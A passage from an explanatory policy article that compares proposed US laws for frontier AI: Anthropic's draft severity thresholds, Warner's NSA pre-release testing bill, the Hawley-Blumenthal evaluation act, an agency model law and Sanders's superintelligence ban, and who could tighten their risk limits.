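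Cimino explained that Anthropic had taken its severity figures from California law, which uses them to define the harms developers must plan for and disclose. Anthropic's draft also uses them to restrict when the government may block a model. Even if a model was certain to kill 40 people, the government could not block it under this provision unless it would also cause enough serious injuries or property damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the draft for apparently tolerating 49 deaths and $999 million in damage. Cimino replied to critics that companies would remain liable and the government would keep its other tools, but he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the figures.

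The draft was also narrower than Anthropic's public position. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a power to block or deter the release of models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", without mentioning imminence. A 1% yearly chance of 5,000 deaths could well count as a significant risk.

Critics also disliked the draft's rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they checked, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim says the draft's provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research are better than the July bill's. Anthropic promised to revise its wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough".

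### Testing before release and standards from an agency

Other proposals would give officials better evidence before a release without setting a level of risk at which they must refuse it. One is in Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which is separate from the bill he tried to pass by unanimous consent in September. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. The NSA could test the model and recommend protections, but the developer would not have to follow them.

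A developer that skipped this step would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, unless it withdrew the model and gave the NSA access within seven days of a warning. The government could therefore push a model off the market if its developer avoided the test, but a bad result would not block the model's release. The invented model could go on sale after 21 days even if the NSA found that it helped people make pathogens.

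The bill's strength is that it would give officials better evidence, because they would have the model itself instead of a company's summary. They would also be less likely to be surprised after release, as they apparently were by Fable 5. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop tests to decide which abilities pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill defines a frontier model by ability instead of computation, so it could cover a small but dangerous model. In effect, the board would help set a binding capability threshold, but crossing it would lead only to testing and registration.

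Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for advanced AI systems, and developers that released a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a maximum risk, so the invented model could go on sale once its developer had complied. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Testing first makes sense if a lack of evidence is the main obstacle to setting a threshold, but it leaves the public exposed to the 1% risk in the meantime.

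An agency could have much more power. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed a model law that would create a dedicated regulator for frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the law would include risk levels, emergency powers, and civil and criminal liability. Such a regulator could put the invented model in a high-risk class and attach strict conditions to its release. Legislators would still need to tell the regulator how to weigh 2,000 lives saved against a small chance of losing 5,000.

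Bernie Sanders's bill avoids this problem by banning a type of system, superintelligent AI. Developers who ignored the ban would go to prison for 20 years, according to TechSpot. Prosecutors would have to show that a system was superintelligent, but they would not need to estimate a probability of disaster. The ban would apply to the invented model only if it were superintelligent.

### Who could change the limit

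The proposals also differ in what officials would know and how easily anyone could tighten the standard.

| Proposal | Could the invented model go on sale? | What officials would see | Who could change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unreasonable risk" | Depends on the court | The developer's safety documents | Courts, one case at a time |
| Duty of care | Yes, with the filter | Usually little before a lawsuit | Courts, one case at a time |
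| Benefit-risk test | Yes | Evaluators' reports at least every six months | Congress for the definition, Commerce for the evaluators' methods |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Yes, unless the Secretary suspends it | The same reports, plus incident reports within 72 hours | Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably | Evaluators' warnings of imminent risk within 72 hours | Congress |
| Warner's bill | Yes, after 21 days | The model and its weights | The risk board for tests, Congress for the rest |
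| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes, after testing | Results of government tests | Congress |

The June House draft came closest to letting an agency adopt a numerical limit. It expressly allowed Commerce to make rules about "thresholds" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, though this power would have expired after three years. Commerce could perhaps have required every developer to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. The hypothetical model would then have needed safeguards that cut its risk by a factor of 100.

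The FRONTIER Act replaces that wording with a power to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, which Commerce must review every year. Those requirements have to address how developers identify their risk thresholds, so Commerce might still be able to set a numerical threshold. But the new wording makes this less certain, and Bullock notes that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. If Congress wants Commerce to set a threshold, it would do better to say so explicitly.

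Under the July bill, Commerce may raise the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that determine which companies the rules cover, but it may not lower them, even to cover companies whose dangerous models take less computation to train.

Anthropic's draft is even more rigid. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That protects developers from a hostile administration, but it also prevents a careful administration from using new evidence to set those standards.

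State legislatures could also tighten the limit, depending on how much authority a federal law left them. Anthropic's draft would have stopped states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The July bill would override state rules on frontier AI disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it doesn't clearly forbid a state from setting a maximum level of risk. Under the bill, California might be able to adopt a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it could not require its own audits or reports to check whether developers met it.
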